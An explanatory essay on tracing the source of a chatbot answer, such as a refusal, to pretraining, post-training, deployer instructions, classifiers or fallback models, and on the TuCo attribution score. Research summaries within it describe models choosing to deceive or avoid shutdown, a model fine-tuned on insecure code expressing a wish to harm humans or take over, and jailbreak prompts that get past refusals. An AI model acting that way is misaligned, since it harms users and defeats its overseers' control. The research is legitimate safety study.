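# Reporting Where an AI Model's Answer Came From: Pretraining, Post-Training and Per-Response Provenance

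## How a chatbot's answer is produced, and what a provenance signal would say about it

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude generate answers with a large language model, a program that learned to write by processing enormous amounts of text. An answer reflects patterns in that text as well as later training in which the model's makers shaped its conduct. A business that builds the model into a product adds its own instructions, and automated filters can block an answer. A provenance signal is any notice, label, score or data field attached to a single response that identifies what produced it. OpenAI and Anthropic already attach partial signals of this kind. It is less clear whether a system could report which influence mattered most for a given answer, or whether knowing this would help anyone.

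Suppose a user asks a chatbot a question and it replies, "I can't help with that." Neither a watermark nor a citation would explain this reply. A watermark is a statistical pattern hidden in generated text so that a detector can recognize it later. It would confirm only that a machine wrote the words, which the user already knew. A citation points to a document where a reader can check a statement, but it does not show why the model made that statement, and a refusal has nothing to cite. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) also treats these topics separately, covering watermarks under the detection of AI-made content and the influence of training stages under explainability.

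### How developers train a model

A language model handles text as tokens, pieces roughly the size of a word. It computes a probability for each possible next token based on the tokens so far. The software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A reply such as "I can't help with that" is therefore produced by several separate picks, each depending on all the text before it, including the user's question. The model computes the probabilities using its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts.

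The organization that trains the model, called the developer here, sets those weights in two phases, which Anthropic calls pre-training and post-training. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over text from books, web pages and code, repeatedly adjusting the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The result is a base model, which continues documents and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Šekrst (2026) observes in *Who Put the I in AI?* that a base model given a question may produce another question, because questions often follow one another in the training text.

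Post-training turns the base model into the assistant that people normally use. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which applies the same next-token training to curated dialogues in which an assistant answers a user's requests well. A developer who wants the model to refuse some requests can include refusals in these dialogues. For the open model OLMo 2, Šekrst puts the SFT text at around 0.6 billion tokens, less than one six-thousandth of the 4 trillion used in pretraining.

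Preference optimization comes next. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick the better of two candidate answers. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the language model toward answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons without a reward model. If the annotators prefer a curt refusal over instructions for stealing passwords, either method makes the refusal more likely. Some developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as math problems.

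Each training stage updates the weights left by the previous one. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a controlled study of OLMo 2, the stages are the main part of pretraining, a further run called mid-training, SFT, DPO and two rounds of reinforcement learning. The stages and their order differ between models. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the checkpoints, or copies saved at different points in training, that developers have released for a few open models. Apertus 1.5 8B went through reinforcement learning before DPO and finished with a separate alignment stage, while one branch of OLMo 3 7B went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning without SFT.

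Developers can deliberately shape a model's behavior during pretraining. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes models with regular safety reflection built into pretraining. In its test of the base models, before any fine-tuning, the success rate of attacks fell from 9.89% to 2.92%, and to 1.01% in a second version. Later training can also use text that resembles pretraining data. Anthropic has further trained base models on synthetic documents, some of which imitate pretraining text and some of which are fictional stories. So a refusal can be deliberate and still come from pretraining, or it can come from a short story used in later training.

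### The system around the model

Users rarely interact with a tuned model by itself. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists memory, custom instructions, monitoring and policy enforcement among the other layers of the product.

Much of this reaches the model as text. The deployer, the business that builds the model into a product or service, typically writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the conversation and may be hidden from the user. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, gives the example of an airline whose system prompt forbids any discussion of current weather. A passenger who asks about a storm learns that the assistant can't discuss it, but not why. The airline probably wants to avoid seeming to give an authoritative forecast of delays.

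The product may also fetch search results, files or the output of other software and add them to the text. This retrieved context can change an answer even though neither the user nor the deployer wrote it. The invisible markers that separate speakers' turns also affect the answer. When Šekrst left them out, the tuned models stopped producing most of what they had learned to write about themselves and largely went back to base-model behavior.

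Other parts work from outside the model. A classifier is a separate automated filter that checks requests or outputs and can block them, and a router decides which model handles a message. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company trained its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly malicious requests and also runs classifiers that send suspicious traffic to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker hacking skills. Such a handover is called a fallback. Routers also switch models for reasons other than misuse. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, said the product might switch models for a single message when a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics.

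### Five origins of the same refusal

A chatbot could produce the reply "I can't help with that" in at least five ways. The most familiar is a trained refusal, which the model writes because it learned to decline during post-training.

Yet the base model might have written the same words. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, reports a test of three base models on 100 harmful requests. They refused 48% on average, against 90% for their chat versions. One explanation offered in the discussion is that "Sorry, I can't help with that" is a very common thing to write on the internet. Several readers doubted that these were base models in the old sense, because the developer of one had mixed instruction data into pretraining, at least by its next generation, and the developer of another had filtered out unsafe text. The third, LLaMA 1, was trained on text collected before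 ChatGPT came out and still refused about half the requests, though often by saying that it did not understand or was not able to. A follow-up check on Pythia 12B, whose training text is public, found a refusal rate of 13%, but the model often produced nonsense. Base models therefore seem to learn some refusal from ordinary web text, but it is hard to say how much.

A refusal can come from both post-training and the base model, since post-training may have made more likely a refusal that the base model could already produce. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared the internals of base and tuned models. The places where the models store facts hardly changed, but the internal direction associated with refusal did. This suggests that post-training meaningfully affects refusals even in models that could already refuse.

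In the airline's app, one line of the system prompt may have caused the refusal. If the refusal came from a classifier block, the model may have written nothing. The sample response in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for deployers, has empty content, so any text the user sees would have to come from the deployer's interface or from a stock explanation that accompanies the block. If a filter passed the request to a fallback model, that model may also have declined, for any of these reasons or because it couldn't do the task.

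The sensible next step depends on which of these happened.

| Origin of the sentence | For the user | For the deployer | For an investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | The developer wanted the model to decline such requests; a stated legitimate purpose may change the answer | The cause lies outside the deployer's own settings; another model may answer | Examine the developer's policies, example dialogues and preference data |
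| Continuation the base model would also have written | The refusal may echo how people write online, and no one need have chosen it | Rewording the prompt may be enough | Run the base model on the same request; a policy document may explain nothing |
| Deployer's instruction | The limit belongs to this product, and another service may help | The deployer can edit the instruction the same day | Obtain the system prompt as it stood at the time |
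| Classifier block | A filter reacted, perhaps wrongly; the user can narrow the request or complain | Retry on another model, or apply for wider access | Obtain the filter's version and the category it reported |
| Answer of a fallback model | The model the user chose did not write this | Complaints about quality concern a different model | Obtain the routing log before trying to reproduce the answer |

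Mistakes about which model produced an answer can mislead both deployers and users. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, warn deployers that their statistics will be wrong if they record the model they requested instead of the one that answered. They also describe the filters as deliberately conservative, so harmless technical work sometimes triggers them. A user who takes the refusal as a judgment on the request can't know this. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude always to be willing to tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't give the reason, so that they can look for help elsewhere. "I can't help with that" meets this standard, but the user still has to guess whether to try another company's app, another model, or the same chatbot with a better-worded question.

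### What software can log and what someone has to estimate

A component record is a log of which parts of the deployed system acted on a response: the model version, the system prompt, the filter and the router. Each leaves an event in ordinary software, such as the deployer's server sending a certain text, the filter returning a result or the router selecting a model. The program that carries out the step can record it as it happens, and the entry is either correct or incorrect.

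A log can show that the airline's instruction was in the system prompt, but not that it caused the refusal, since the model might have declined anyway. The deployer can easily test this by deleting the instruction and sending the request again several times.

A training-stage signal estimates how much pretraining or post-training shaped the response, but it does not correspond to any event in the response's generation. When the model produces the word "can't", the computer runs one calculation with one set of weights, which every stage of training has altered. None of the numbers is marked as coming from SFT or DPO. Šekrst compares this to tasting ice cream, where the taster cannot tell from the sweetness whether the sugar was added before freezing, after freezing, or with the topping.

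An investigator can give the same request to the base model, or to the checkpoint from the end of SFT, and see whether the refusal appears. They can also search the training text. Šekrst counted the phrase "as an AI language model" and found no occurrences in the Pile, Pythia's pretraining text of about 383 billion tokens, and 0.28 per billion tokens in Dolma, a close stand-in for the text behind OLMo 2. In OLMo 2's fine-tuning dialogues, the rate was between 2,400 and 2,900 per billion, which clearly points to fine-tuning as the phrase's source. A search is less useful for "I can't help with that", which is plain English and probably common in both pretraining and fine-tuning text.

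Suppose a clean comparison shows that the base model refuses a certain request half the time and the tuned model refuses it nearly always. Post-training made refusal more likely, but how much it contributed to any one refusal depends on how that contribution is defined.

Outsiders mostly lack the materials to trace where an answer came from. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a release that includes data, code and intermediate checkpoints for all stages of development, but open-weight models generally come as only a final checkpoint, and Qwen 3 32B does not even have a public base model. Šekrst notes that outside researchers cannot trace answers from the leading commercial models at all. The models' developers could, if they have kept the intermediate checkpoints.

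### Where the signal would go

A person in a chat window would see the signal as a short notice. OpenAI shows "This content can't be shown" when an answer fails an additional safety check, which at least identifies a filter as the cause. By contrast, The Decoder reported that users got no notification when ChatGPT's router began moving emotional conversations to a stricter model, and could find out only by asking. A notice has room for about one fact, and it has to make sense to someone who has never heard of post-training. "A filter stopped this answer" meets both requirements, but a percentage for the influence of pretraining would need an explanation longer than the notice.

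A deployer's software can handle more detail, such as the name of the model that answered, in a data field returned with the response. The deployer decides how to use this information. The airline's app might connect the passenger to a staff member if the airline's own instruction caused the refusal, or try a different model if a classifier caused it.

Investigators, whether they work for a court, a regulator or the developer, would want a file with the full system prompt, the retrieved documents, the filter results and the version of every component. Access would have to be narrow, because the file would contain private conversations and the deployer's business instructions. A request ID can link a complaint to its file. OpenAI asks people who report repeated mistaken blocks to send the ID if they have it, along with the date, the time and the exact message. Training-stage estimates could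 be included most easily in this file, because they would be needed only for disputed refusals. Computing them would require the developer to still have the base model and the checkpoints behind the version that gave the answer.

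## What it could mean for an answer to come mainly from one training stage

Suppose a developer has kept its base model, and an investigator asks to what extent post-training produced the reply "I can't help with that". The developer first has to decide what to compute. It could check whether the base model would have said the same thing (a counterfactual definition), split the model's internal computation into a pretraining part and a post-training part (an additive definition), or identify which training examples influenced the reply (a data-based definition). These definitions can lead to different conclusions about the same reply.

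### Would the base model have said the same?

The most direct test gives both models the same conversation and compares the probabilities they assign to the words of the reply. For each token, the log ratio is

log p_tuned(token) − log p_base(token)

where both probabilities depend on the preceding text. A positive value means that post-training made the token more likely. The probability of a whole reply is the product of its token probabilities, so the log ratios of the tokens add up to the log ratio of the reply. With invented probabilities and natural logarithms, the calculation for the first four tokens runs as follows:

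| Token | Base model | Tuned model | Ratio | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.02 | 0.80 | 40 | 3.69 |
| can't | 0.30 | 0.90 | 3 | 1.10 |
| help | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.06 | 0.05 |
| with | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.02 | 0.02 |
| Whole phrase | 0.005 | 0.66 | 129 | 4.86 |

The tuned model is about 129 times as likely as the base model to write this phrase, and the first token accounts for about three quarters of the log ratio. Given "I", the base model would finish the phrase about 26% of the time, and given "I can't", about 86% of the time. In this example, post-training has mostly changed how the reply begins.

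Real models can show the same pattern. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) compared base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning on math. When both models were given the same preceding text, the difference between their predictions peaked at the first two tokens of a response and stayed small after that. The researchers then started the Olmo-3-7B base model's responses with two tokens (a period with line breaks and the word "Okay"). This raised its accuracy on a standard set of math problems from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the version trained with reinforcement learning. Different openings also led base models to refuse or comply in different ways, so refusals may depend on their first words too, although the token-by-token comparison covered only math.

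Reinforcement learning changed little beyond the choice of two tokens, but on many of the problems that choice determined whether the model found the solution. It is therefore hard to say whether post-training contributed a lot or a little.

The log ratio also depends on exact wording. A base model that would have written "Sorry, I can't do that" may give "I can't help with that" a low probability. The log ratio would then suggest that the refusal came from post-training, even though the base model would have refused too. To compare refusals regardless of wording, a developer would have to sample many replies from both models and count the refusals. This would estimate how often each model refuses, but wouldn't show whether the base model would have refused on this occasion.

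Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, give a more general definition that applies to any stage. They subtract the score that a response gets from a model that skipped one stage's updates, but went through all the others, from the score it gets from the final model. If the score is the log probability of the reply and the stage is all of post-training, the result is exactly the 4.86 in the table. The definition is much less useful for pretraining. A network trained from random weights on only a comparatively small set of dialogues would probably write poor English at best, so nearly every fluent answer would count as an effect of pretraining. It makes more sense to ask about the effect of some part of the pretraining text, such as the refusals in it.

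Properly removing a stage means retraining the model without it. To avoid this, Zhang, Du and colleagues estimated how the change made at each training step carries through the later steps, and checked the estimates against actual retraining. For a language model that classified toxic comments, the correlation was 0.86 for the earliest of three stages and at least 0.97 for the other two. For a model that classified photographs of faces, it was only 0.55 for the earliest stage and 0.84 for the last. Their bound on the error grows exponentially with the amount of training that follows a stage, which suggests that pretraining is the hardest stage to assess. They leave open whether the method can work for large models.

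### Splitting the computation in two

*TuCo* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2025) instead measures each stage's contribution inside the model. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which adds to a running internal state. At every layer, *TuCo* also runs the base model's version of that layer on the tuned model's current state. It attributes the base layer's output to pretraining and whatever the tuned layer adds beyond that to fine-tuning. In an invented example, if the base layer would push the state 5 units toward "can't" and the tuned layer pushes it 8, *TuCo* attributes 5 to pretraining and 3 to fine-tuning.

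The two parts always add up exactly. The method can also detect changes that don't affect the next token but influence later ones, which a comparison of outputs might miss. The Tuning Contribution score reduces the split to a number between 0 and 1.

The pretraining and fine-tuning components can add up exactly without having separate causes. At layer 20, for example, the base layer works on a state that fine-tuning has already altered in the previous 19 layers, so some of what the method assigns to pretraining is a reaction to fine-tuning. A component's size is also a poor guide to what it did. Fine-tuning could strongly affect how politely the model refused but barely affect whether it refused.

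### Which training examples mattered

Under a data-based definition, an example mattered if the response would have been less likely without it. A developer could then add up the influence of all the examples in each stage. Attribution methods try to estimate this influence without retraining, but Wang and colleagues tested it directly by changing the data and retraining.

Researchers noticed that "Okay" opened 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces (machine-written worked solutions) in the mid-training data of Olmo-3-7B. They replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a mid-training mix of 10 billion tokens and retrained the model from the same intermediate checkpoint. With an opening that ended in "Chicken", accuracy on the math problems rose from 2.4% to 37.2%. Given the same opening on one problem, a model trained on the unedited data had made up a question about chicken nuggets. This is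 unusually clear evidence that particular training text caused a particular behavior.

But "Okay" still brought accuracy to 38.3% after the researchers removed "okay" from the mid-training data, perhaps because the word had already helped before mid-training began. The effect disappeared only when they also used "Okay" to introduce questions. Removal alone would therefore have suggested that the mid-training examples with "okay" didn't matter, even though the chicken experiment shows that such examples are enough to create the effect.

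### When both stages play a part

Philosophers call an outcome like this overdetermined. In a well-known example, two people throw rocks at a bottle, and either rock alone would have broken it. The bottle still breaks if one throw is taken away, so by a counterfactual test, neither person made a difference.

Refusals are a likely case, since some base models already refuse and post-training teaches refusal again. If the base model gives a refusal a probability of 0.95 and the tuned model gives it 0.97, the log ratio is close to zero, even if the post-training dialogues alone would have taught the model to refuse.

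Examining a model's internals can help a little in showing what each training stage contributed. *Base LLMs refuse too* found that removing a single direction from the internal states of the base versions of Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B stopped them from refusing. Chat training seemed to strengthen the same mechanism. Removing a direction did not stop the base version of LLaMA 1 7B from refusing, and chat training seemed to have added a different mechanism. Post-training may therefore have done quite different things in models whose base versions all refused some of the same requests.

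Other behaviors need both stages. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained small models entirely on synthetic math problems, so they knew exactly what each stage contained. They put the same kinds of calculation into different story settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. When a setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning failed to teach the model to solve problems in it. When very simple examples from the setting made up 1%, the same reinforcement learning taught the model to solve problems there, even ones with 20 operations.

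One way to divide credit in such cases is the Shapley value, from game theory. Each contributor's share is the average amount it adds when it joins, taken over every order in which the contributors could join. Suppose a model answers correctly only if it has had both pretraining and post-training. In either order, the first stage to join adds nothing and the second adds everything, so each gets half the credit.

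Now suppose that either stage alone would have been enough. Whichever stage is added first gets all the credit, so each again gets one half when averaged over the two orders. A notice reading "50% pretraining, 50% post-training" would fit both cases, even though removing either stage would change the answer only when both are necessary. The split would also be the same for a recipe, a refusal or a proof, as long as both stages were necessary, so it doesn't help the reader find the cause.

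Training stages can reverse each other's effects. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, varying only the text about AI. They tested the models on scenarios with two options, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown. Adding synthetic documents about misbehaving AI raised the base model's share of misaligned choices from 45% to 51%. After identical post-training, however, the model trained with these documents made fewer misaligned choices than the model trained without them. Early exposure may have made the bad behavior easier for post-training to target. Because the effect changed direction, a single score for the documents' contribution would depend on whether it was measured before or after post-training.

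### How to question a base model

Every comparison with a base model also depends on the prompt, because a base model may not treat the text as a conversation. *Base LLMs refuse too* first gave the Gemma 2 9B base model the chat version's usual format, but the model mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense, so the paper used a different format.

The choice of prompt can determine the result. Pythia 12B refused only 13% of harmful requests when the prompt used plain labels for the user and the assistant. It refused all of them when the prompt began with a short description of a helpful, polite AI assistant talking to a curious user, although many of these refusals were claims that it did not understand or could not do the task. One reader of the post suggested that a base model would probably expect a "henchman" to have fewer scruples than an "assistant".

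The score for the invented refusal is just as sensitive to the base model's prompt. If a different prompt raised the base model's probability for "I" from 0.02 to 0.40 and changed nothing else, the total log ratio would fall from 4.86 to 1.87. The user would see the same answer, but post-training would seem to have contributed much less to it. A developer who reported such a score would also need to publish the base model's prompt and use it for every response. Otherwise the developer could search for prompts that made almost any behavior look as if it came from pretraining.

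### Where pretraining ends

The comparison so far is based on the assumption that a base model has learned only from general text. That was already doubtful for some of the models in the refusal tests, and more recent work makes the distinction between pretraining and post-training even less clear.

*Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes RefuseWeb, a dataset made from web pages that a classifier had rated as significantly harmful. Each page became a dialogue in which a user makes a harmful request and an assistant politely declines and explains why, often with personal names or occupations replacing the labels "User" and "Assistant" for variety. A base model trained on these dialogues has learned to refuse before post-training starts. If it refuses, a comparison with the tuned model would assign the refusal to pretraining, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the model had just picked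 it up from the internet.

Mid-training makes it harder to separate pretraining from post-training. It often uses the same next-token objective as pretraining, but with better or more specialized text, some of it in the form of instructions and answers. Tice and colleagues count it as part of pretraining. They found that documents about well-behaved AI had most of their effect even when they appeared only in the final 10% of base-model training. Someone who counted mid-training as post-training would attribute that effect to post-training, even though the model would be the same.

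Anthropic notes that text about earlier AI chatbots has entered pretraining data and seems to affect how current assistants behave. A phrase that one company taught its chatbot in post-training can therefore reach another company's base model through web pages. The second company's model then learns the phrase in pretraining, even though someone originally wrote it for a post-training dataset.

### The stage does not reveal the intention

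Post-training has some effects that nobody planned, and developers include some pretraining text on purpose. A user who learns that a refusal came from post-training could therefore be wrong to assume that the developer wanted it.

| | The developer intended the effect | The developer did not intend it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Refusals learned from dialogues like those in RefuseWeb | Misaligned choices learned from ordinary web text about AI |
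| Post-training | Refusals learned from example dialogues | Hostile answers after training on insecure code |

For the pretraining row, Tice and colleagues have evidence of both kinds. The base model they trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned option 45% of the time, and filtering out most of the text about AI reduced this to 31%. Presumably nobody had written that text to influence a model. Instead adding synthetic documents about AI behaving well, around 1% of the training text, reduced the rate to 9%. On questions for which they had generated no documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%, so the model had learned more than answers to specific questions.

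The effect of deliberately adding documents also lasted through post-training. When both models had a system prompt encouraging good behavior, the one trained with the added documents chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, against 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. Both had the same post-training, so the difference must come from the pretraining data. The models were fairly small and answered multiple-choice questions, so these percentages may not apply to how a commercial chatbot behaves.

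Accidental effects of post-training can be stranger. *The persona selection model*, an essay from Anthropic, discusses an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming tasks. The model then expressed a desire to harm humans or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code. Another model, fine-tuned to use archaic names for birds, answered other questions as if it were living in the 19th century and said that the United States had 38 states. The number of states was presumably in the pretraining text, but the model gave it because of the fine-tuning. It is hard to decide which stage a notice should name as the main source of that answer.

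Post-training can also make a model worse at tasks it was not meant to affect. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), supervised fine-tuning for math lowered average scores on six benchmarks unrelated to math by 4 to 8 percentage points, while reinforcement learning left them about the same. A wrong answer to a history question might therefore be an unwanted effect of post-training.

None of the definitions can recover the intention, because the weights don't record why someone chose a training example. A developer would have to record the reasons separately, for instance in notes on why it added a dataset and what behavior it expected.

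### Does post-training select or add?

Researchers have long disagreed about what post-training does in general. Some think it mostly selects among behaviors that pretraining has already made possible, while others think it can add new ones. If post-training only ever selected, every answer would originate in pretraining, and post-training would explain only why the user saw that answer rather than another.

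*The persona selection model* sets out a version of the selecting view, in which a base model learns to imitate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems. Post-training then raises the probability of the versions of the assistant character who would have given the answers in the training examples. According to the essay, post-training can also teach new skills, such as using Anthropic's own format for calling software tools, which no character in the pretraining text knew.

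Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, found a way to measure how much post-training has to supply. They ask for the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it can use the model:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length of P : the score of P on task T, using weights θ, is at least δ }

The program might contain a prompt, a few compressed training examples or some small changes to the weights. No one can compute the minimum length, so the researchers looked for short programs that worked, which gives an upper limit on it. For some tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes, about the size of one image, was enough to get strong performance out of a pretrained model. This supports the selecting view, since so little information could hardly teach a model mathematics or a foreign language from scratch.

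Critics of that view had pointed out that performance on many tasks keeps improving with a lot more fine-tuning, which seems odd if the ability is already there. The measurements partly support their objection. Getting the best performance out of a pretrained model could take megabytes or even gigabytes of information, and post-training reduced this by several orders of magnitude. So even if pretraining makes an ability reachable, post-training may make it much easier to use.

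Another argument for selection is mathematical. *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (2025) treats RLHF as reweighting the base model's outputs, which cannot produce a line of reasoning to which the base model gives zero probability. But in practice, a language model gives nearly every sequence of tokens some tiny probability, so this rules out very little. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) uses a more practical test, counting a behavior as already present only if the base model can produce it within realistic limits on sampling and further training. By this standard, a better score after post-training isn't enough to show that a model has learned something new.

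Researchers usually test this by giving the base model many attempts. If the base model solves a problem at least once in a hundred tries, training that makes it succeed on the first try has probably only selected a solution the model could already produce. The results of these tests are mixed. In *KARL* (2026), a model trained with reinforcement learning to work as an agent did better with two attempts than its base model did with sixteen. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* applied reinforcement learning directly to pretraining checkpoints and found better results on school math problems with both one attempt and 32. These are good signs that training added something, but a base model might still have found the solutions with a few hundred more tries.

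Controlled experiments by Zhang, Neubig and Yue explain much of the disagreement. Their models had seen problems with two to ten operations in pretraining. On these problems, reinforcement learning improved the first attempt but not the chance that at least one of 128 attempts would succeed, as the selecting view would predict. On harder problems, it also improved that chance, by up to 42 percentage points, provided the training problems were just beyond what the base model could do reliably. The models were tiny and the problems artificial, but only a setup like this lets researchers know for certain what was in the pretraining data.

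Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the question has no general answer because it depends on what the base model can already do. If the base model sometimes produces a complete solution, post-training can amplify it. If it can carry out each step but not combine them, post-training has to teach the combination. If it lacks some of the steps, post-training has to teach those too. In tests on three small models, reinforcement learning sometimes failed to teach the combination even when the model had mastered every step.

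This seems right to me as a description of the evidence on skills, but refusals are harder to place.

Base models can already write refusals, which suggests that post-training selects them rather than creating them. Yet Anthropic cites research that found that a small share of internal features, under 1% in one study, are specific to tuned models, and that these features often relate to refusal. Post-training may therefore select the words "I can't help with that" while adding some of the machinery that decides when to use them. If the base model can't complete a long task in any realistic number of attempts, it is fairer to say that post-training taught the model to do it. The same chatbot can produce both kinds of answer in one conversation, so a developer could not make one judgment about the whole model and apply it to every response.

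## Measurements that compare a tuned model with its base model

A researcher who has both the base and tuned versions of a model can run them on the same prompt and compare their internal states or the words they would produce. The Tuning Contribution, or TuCo, is the most direct attempt to turn such a comparison into a score for a single answer. Nuti and colleagues present it to general readers as "a simple percentage" and give "30% tuning contribution" as an example. A provenance notice could print that number, so it matters what the number measures.

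### How TuCo arrives at a score

At each layer, TuCo compares what the layer's base and tuned versions would add to the tuned model's hidden state, which is a long list of numbers. The base version's output is the pretraining component, and the difference between the two outputs is the fine-tuning component. The tuned model then continues from its own state, so the measurement doesn't affect the answer.

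After the last layer, the software adds up each component across all the layers. It uses only the state at the last token of the prompt, because the model computes the first token of its reply from that state. The score compares the sizes of the two sums:

TuCo = ‖sum of fine-tuning components‖ / (‖sum of pretraining components‖ + ‖sum of fine-tuning components‖)

The bars stand for the size of a list, which is the sum of its numbers with any minus signs ignored. In an invented model with three layers and only two numbers in each hidden state, the calculation could look like this:

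| Layer | Pretraining component | Fine-tuning component |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (2, −1) | (−2, 1) |
| 3 | (1, 2) | (2, 1) |
| Sum | (6, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Size of the sum | 8 | 3 |

The score is 3 / (8 + 3), or about 0.27. Some of fine-tuning's effect canceled out, because its first number went up by 1, down by 2 and up by 2. If the software had measured the size of each layer's contribution and then added the sizes, fine-tuning would have received 7 out of 17, or about 0.41. A notice would have to print one of these figures, though neither is wrong.

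Nuti and colleagues derived the score from a limit on how far apart the final states of the two models can be:

distance ≤ L · M · (1 + B)^L · β / (1 − β)

Here L is the number of layers, M is the largest output a base layer can produce, and B limits how strongly a base layer reacts to a change in its input. β is the largest share of the accumulated contributions that the fine-tuning component reaches at any layer. If β is small enough, the two models must end in similar states. TuCo instead uses the share after the last layer, which makes the score easier to read because the percentages for pretraining and fine-tuning always add up to 100. But the limit no longer applies to this score, because a large fine-tuning effect in the middle layers could cancel out by the end. The limit is also very loose for deep models. With 32 layers and B equal to 1, the factor (1 + B)^L is over 4 billion.

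The score can be well above zero even when both models end in the same state. Suppose the hidden state is a single number that starts at 0. The base model's first layer adds 1 and its second layer adds a number equal to its input, so the model ends at 2. The tuned model's first layer adds 2 and its second adds nothing, so it also ends at 2. Given the tuned model's states, the base layers would have added 1 and then 2, for a total of 3. The fine-tuning component is therefore +1 and then −2, for a total of −1, and the score is 1 / (3 + 1), or 25%.

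Nuti and colleagues use an example of this kind to show what comparing outputs would miss. Detecting this is an advantage for someone studying the inside of a model. But a user who read "25% fine-tuning" would probably assume that the answer would have been somewhat different without fine-tuning, and here it would have been exactly the same.

The two kinds of measure also gave different results in a real model, Llama 2 7B. Each prompt contained a series of questions answered "No", followed by a harmless question about whether it would rain that day. As the number of these examples grew, TuCo at first went up, while the difference between the two models' final states went down.

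### What the score responds to

The tests covered open models with up to 13 billion weights. As a sanity check, Nuti and colleagues compared chats, which resemble fine-tuning data, with 97-token excerpts from web pages, which resemble pretraining data. They reported the AUC (area under the curve), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen chat scores higher than a randomly chosen web excerpt. An AUC of 1 means that every chat scores higher than every web excerpt, 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value below 0.5 means that the web excerpts usually score higher.

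| Model | Chats above web text | English above Swahili and Malayalam | Japanese above Swahili and Malayalam | Other prompts above successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.0 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna 1.5 13B | 0.99 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.94 |
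| Mistral 0.1 7B | 0.98 | – | – | – |
| Mistral 0.2 7B | 0.89 | – | – | – |
| Zephyr Gemma 7B | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.23 | – |

Eight of the nine models passed the check easily. The check was not hard, though, because chats and web pages differ in format and subject as well as in the training stage they resemble. It is unclear why the ninth model, Zephyr Gemma, did so much worse.

Changing the size of the fine-tuning component changes what models do, which is a better reason to take the component seriously. The researchers multiplied it by factors between 0.75 and 1.25 at every layer and tested the models on 23 sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions about personality, politics and religion. Choosing the factor to reduce agreement with the statements lowered average agreement by 2.8% to 25.2%, depending on the model. Choosing it to increase agreement had a smaller effect, of 1.6% to 5.2%. In Llama 2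 13B, a 25% larger component raised agreement with Christian beliefs by 24%. On a general knowledge test with 57 subjects, choosing the best factor for each subject improved average scores by 1.0% to 2.7%.

These experiments intervene on the component, so they show that it affects behavior. But the researchers changed the component for all the questions at once, and the results are averages over many questions. Even when the component is large for a particular prompt, making it smaller might not change the model's answer.

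Language strongly affected the score for harmful requests, which the researchers measured in five languages. In Llama 2 13B, the scores followed each language's share of the web, from English at about half of web content down to Swahili and Malayalam at less than 0.1%. This fits the idea that fine-tuning has less influence in languages with little fine-tuning data. However, the amount of web text can't be the whole explanation, because in Gemma 7B, Japanese requests nearly always scored lower than requests in Swahili or Malayalam, although there is far more Japanese text on the web.

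Prompts designed to get around a model's refusals also tended to lower the score. Nuti and colleagues then tested whether the score was lower when such a prompt succeeded in getting the model to answer a harmful request it had been trained to refuse. They sampled eight short replies to each prompt and counted the prompt as successful if at least two were not refusals. The AUC for separating successful prompts from the others was between 0.83 and 0.94 in four models, 0.66 in Vicuna 13B and 0.51 in Llama 3 8B. Only 0.24% of the prompts succeeded in Llama 3 8B, so its AUC is weak evidence either way. The other prompts included harmless ones, so part of the separation may have been between strange prompts and ordinary ones.

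### What a deployer could conclude from a score

The way the researchers counted successes reveals a basic problem with using TuCo as a provenance signal. The software takes the score at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything, so every reply to that prompt has the same score. If a prompt produced six refusals and two harmful answers, TuCo couldn't distinguish the refusals from the harmful answers.

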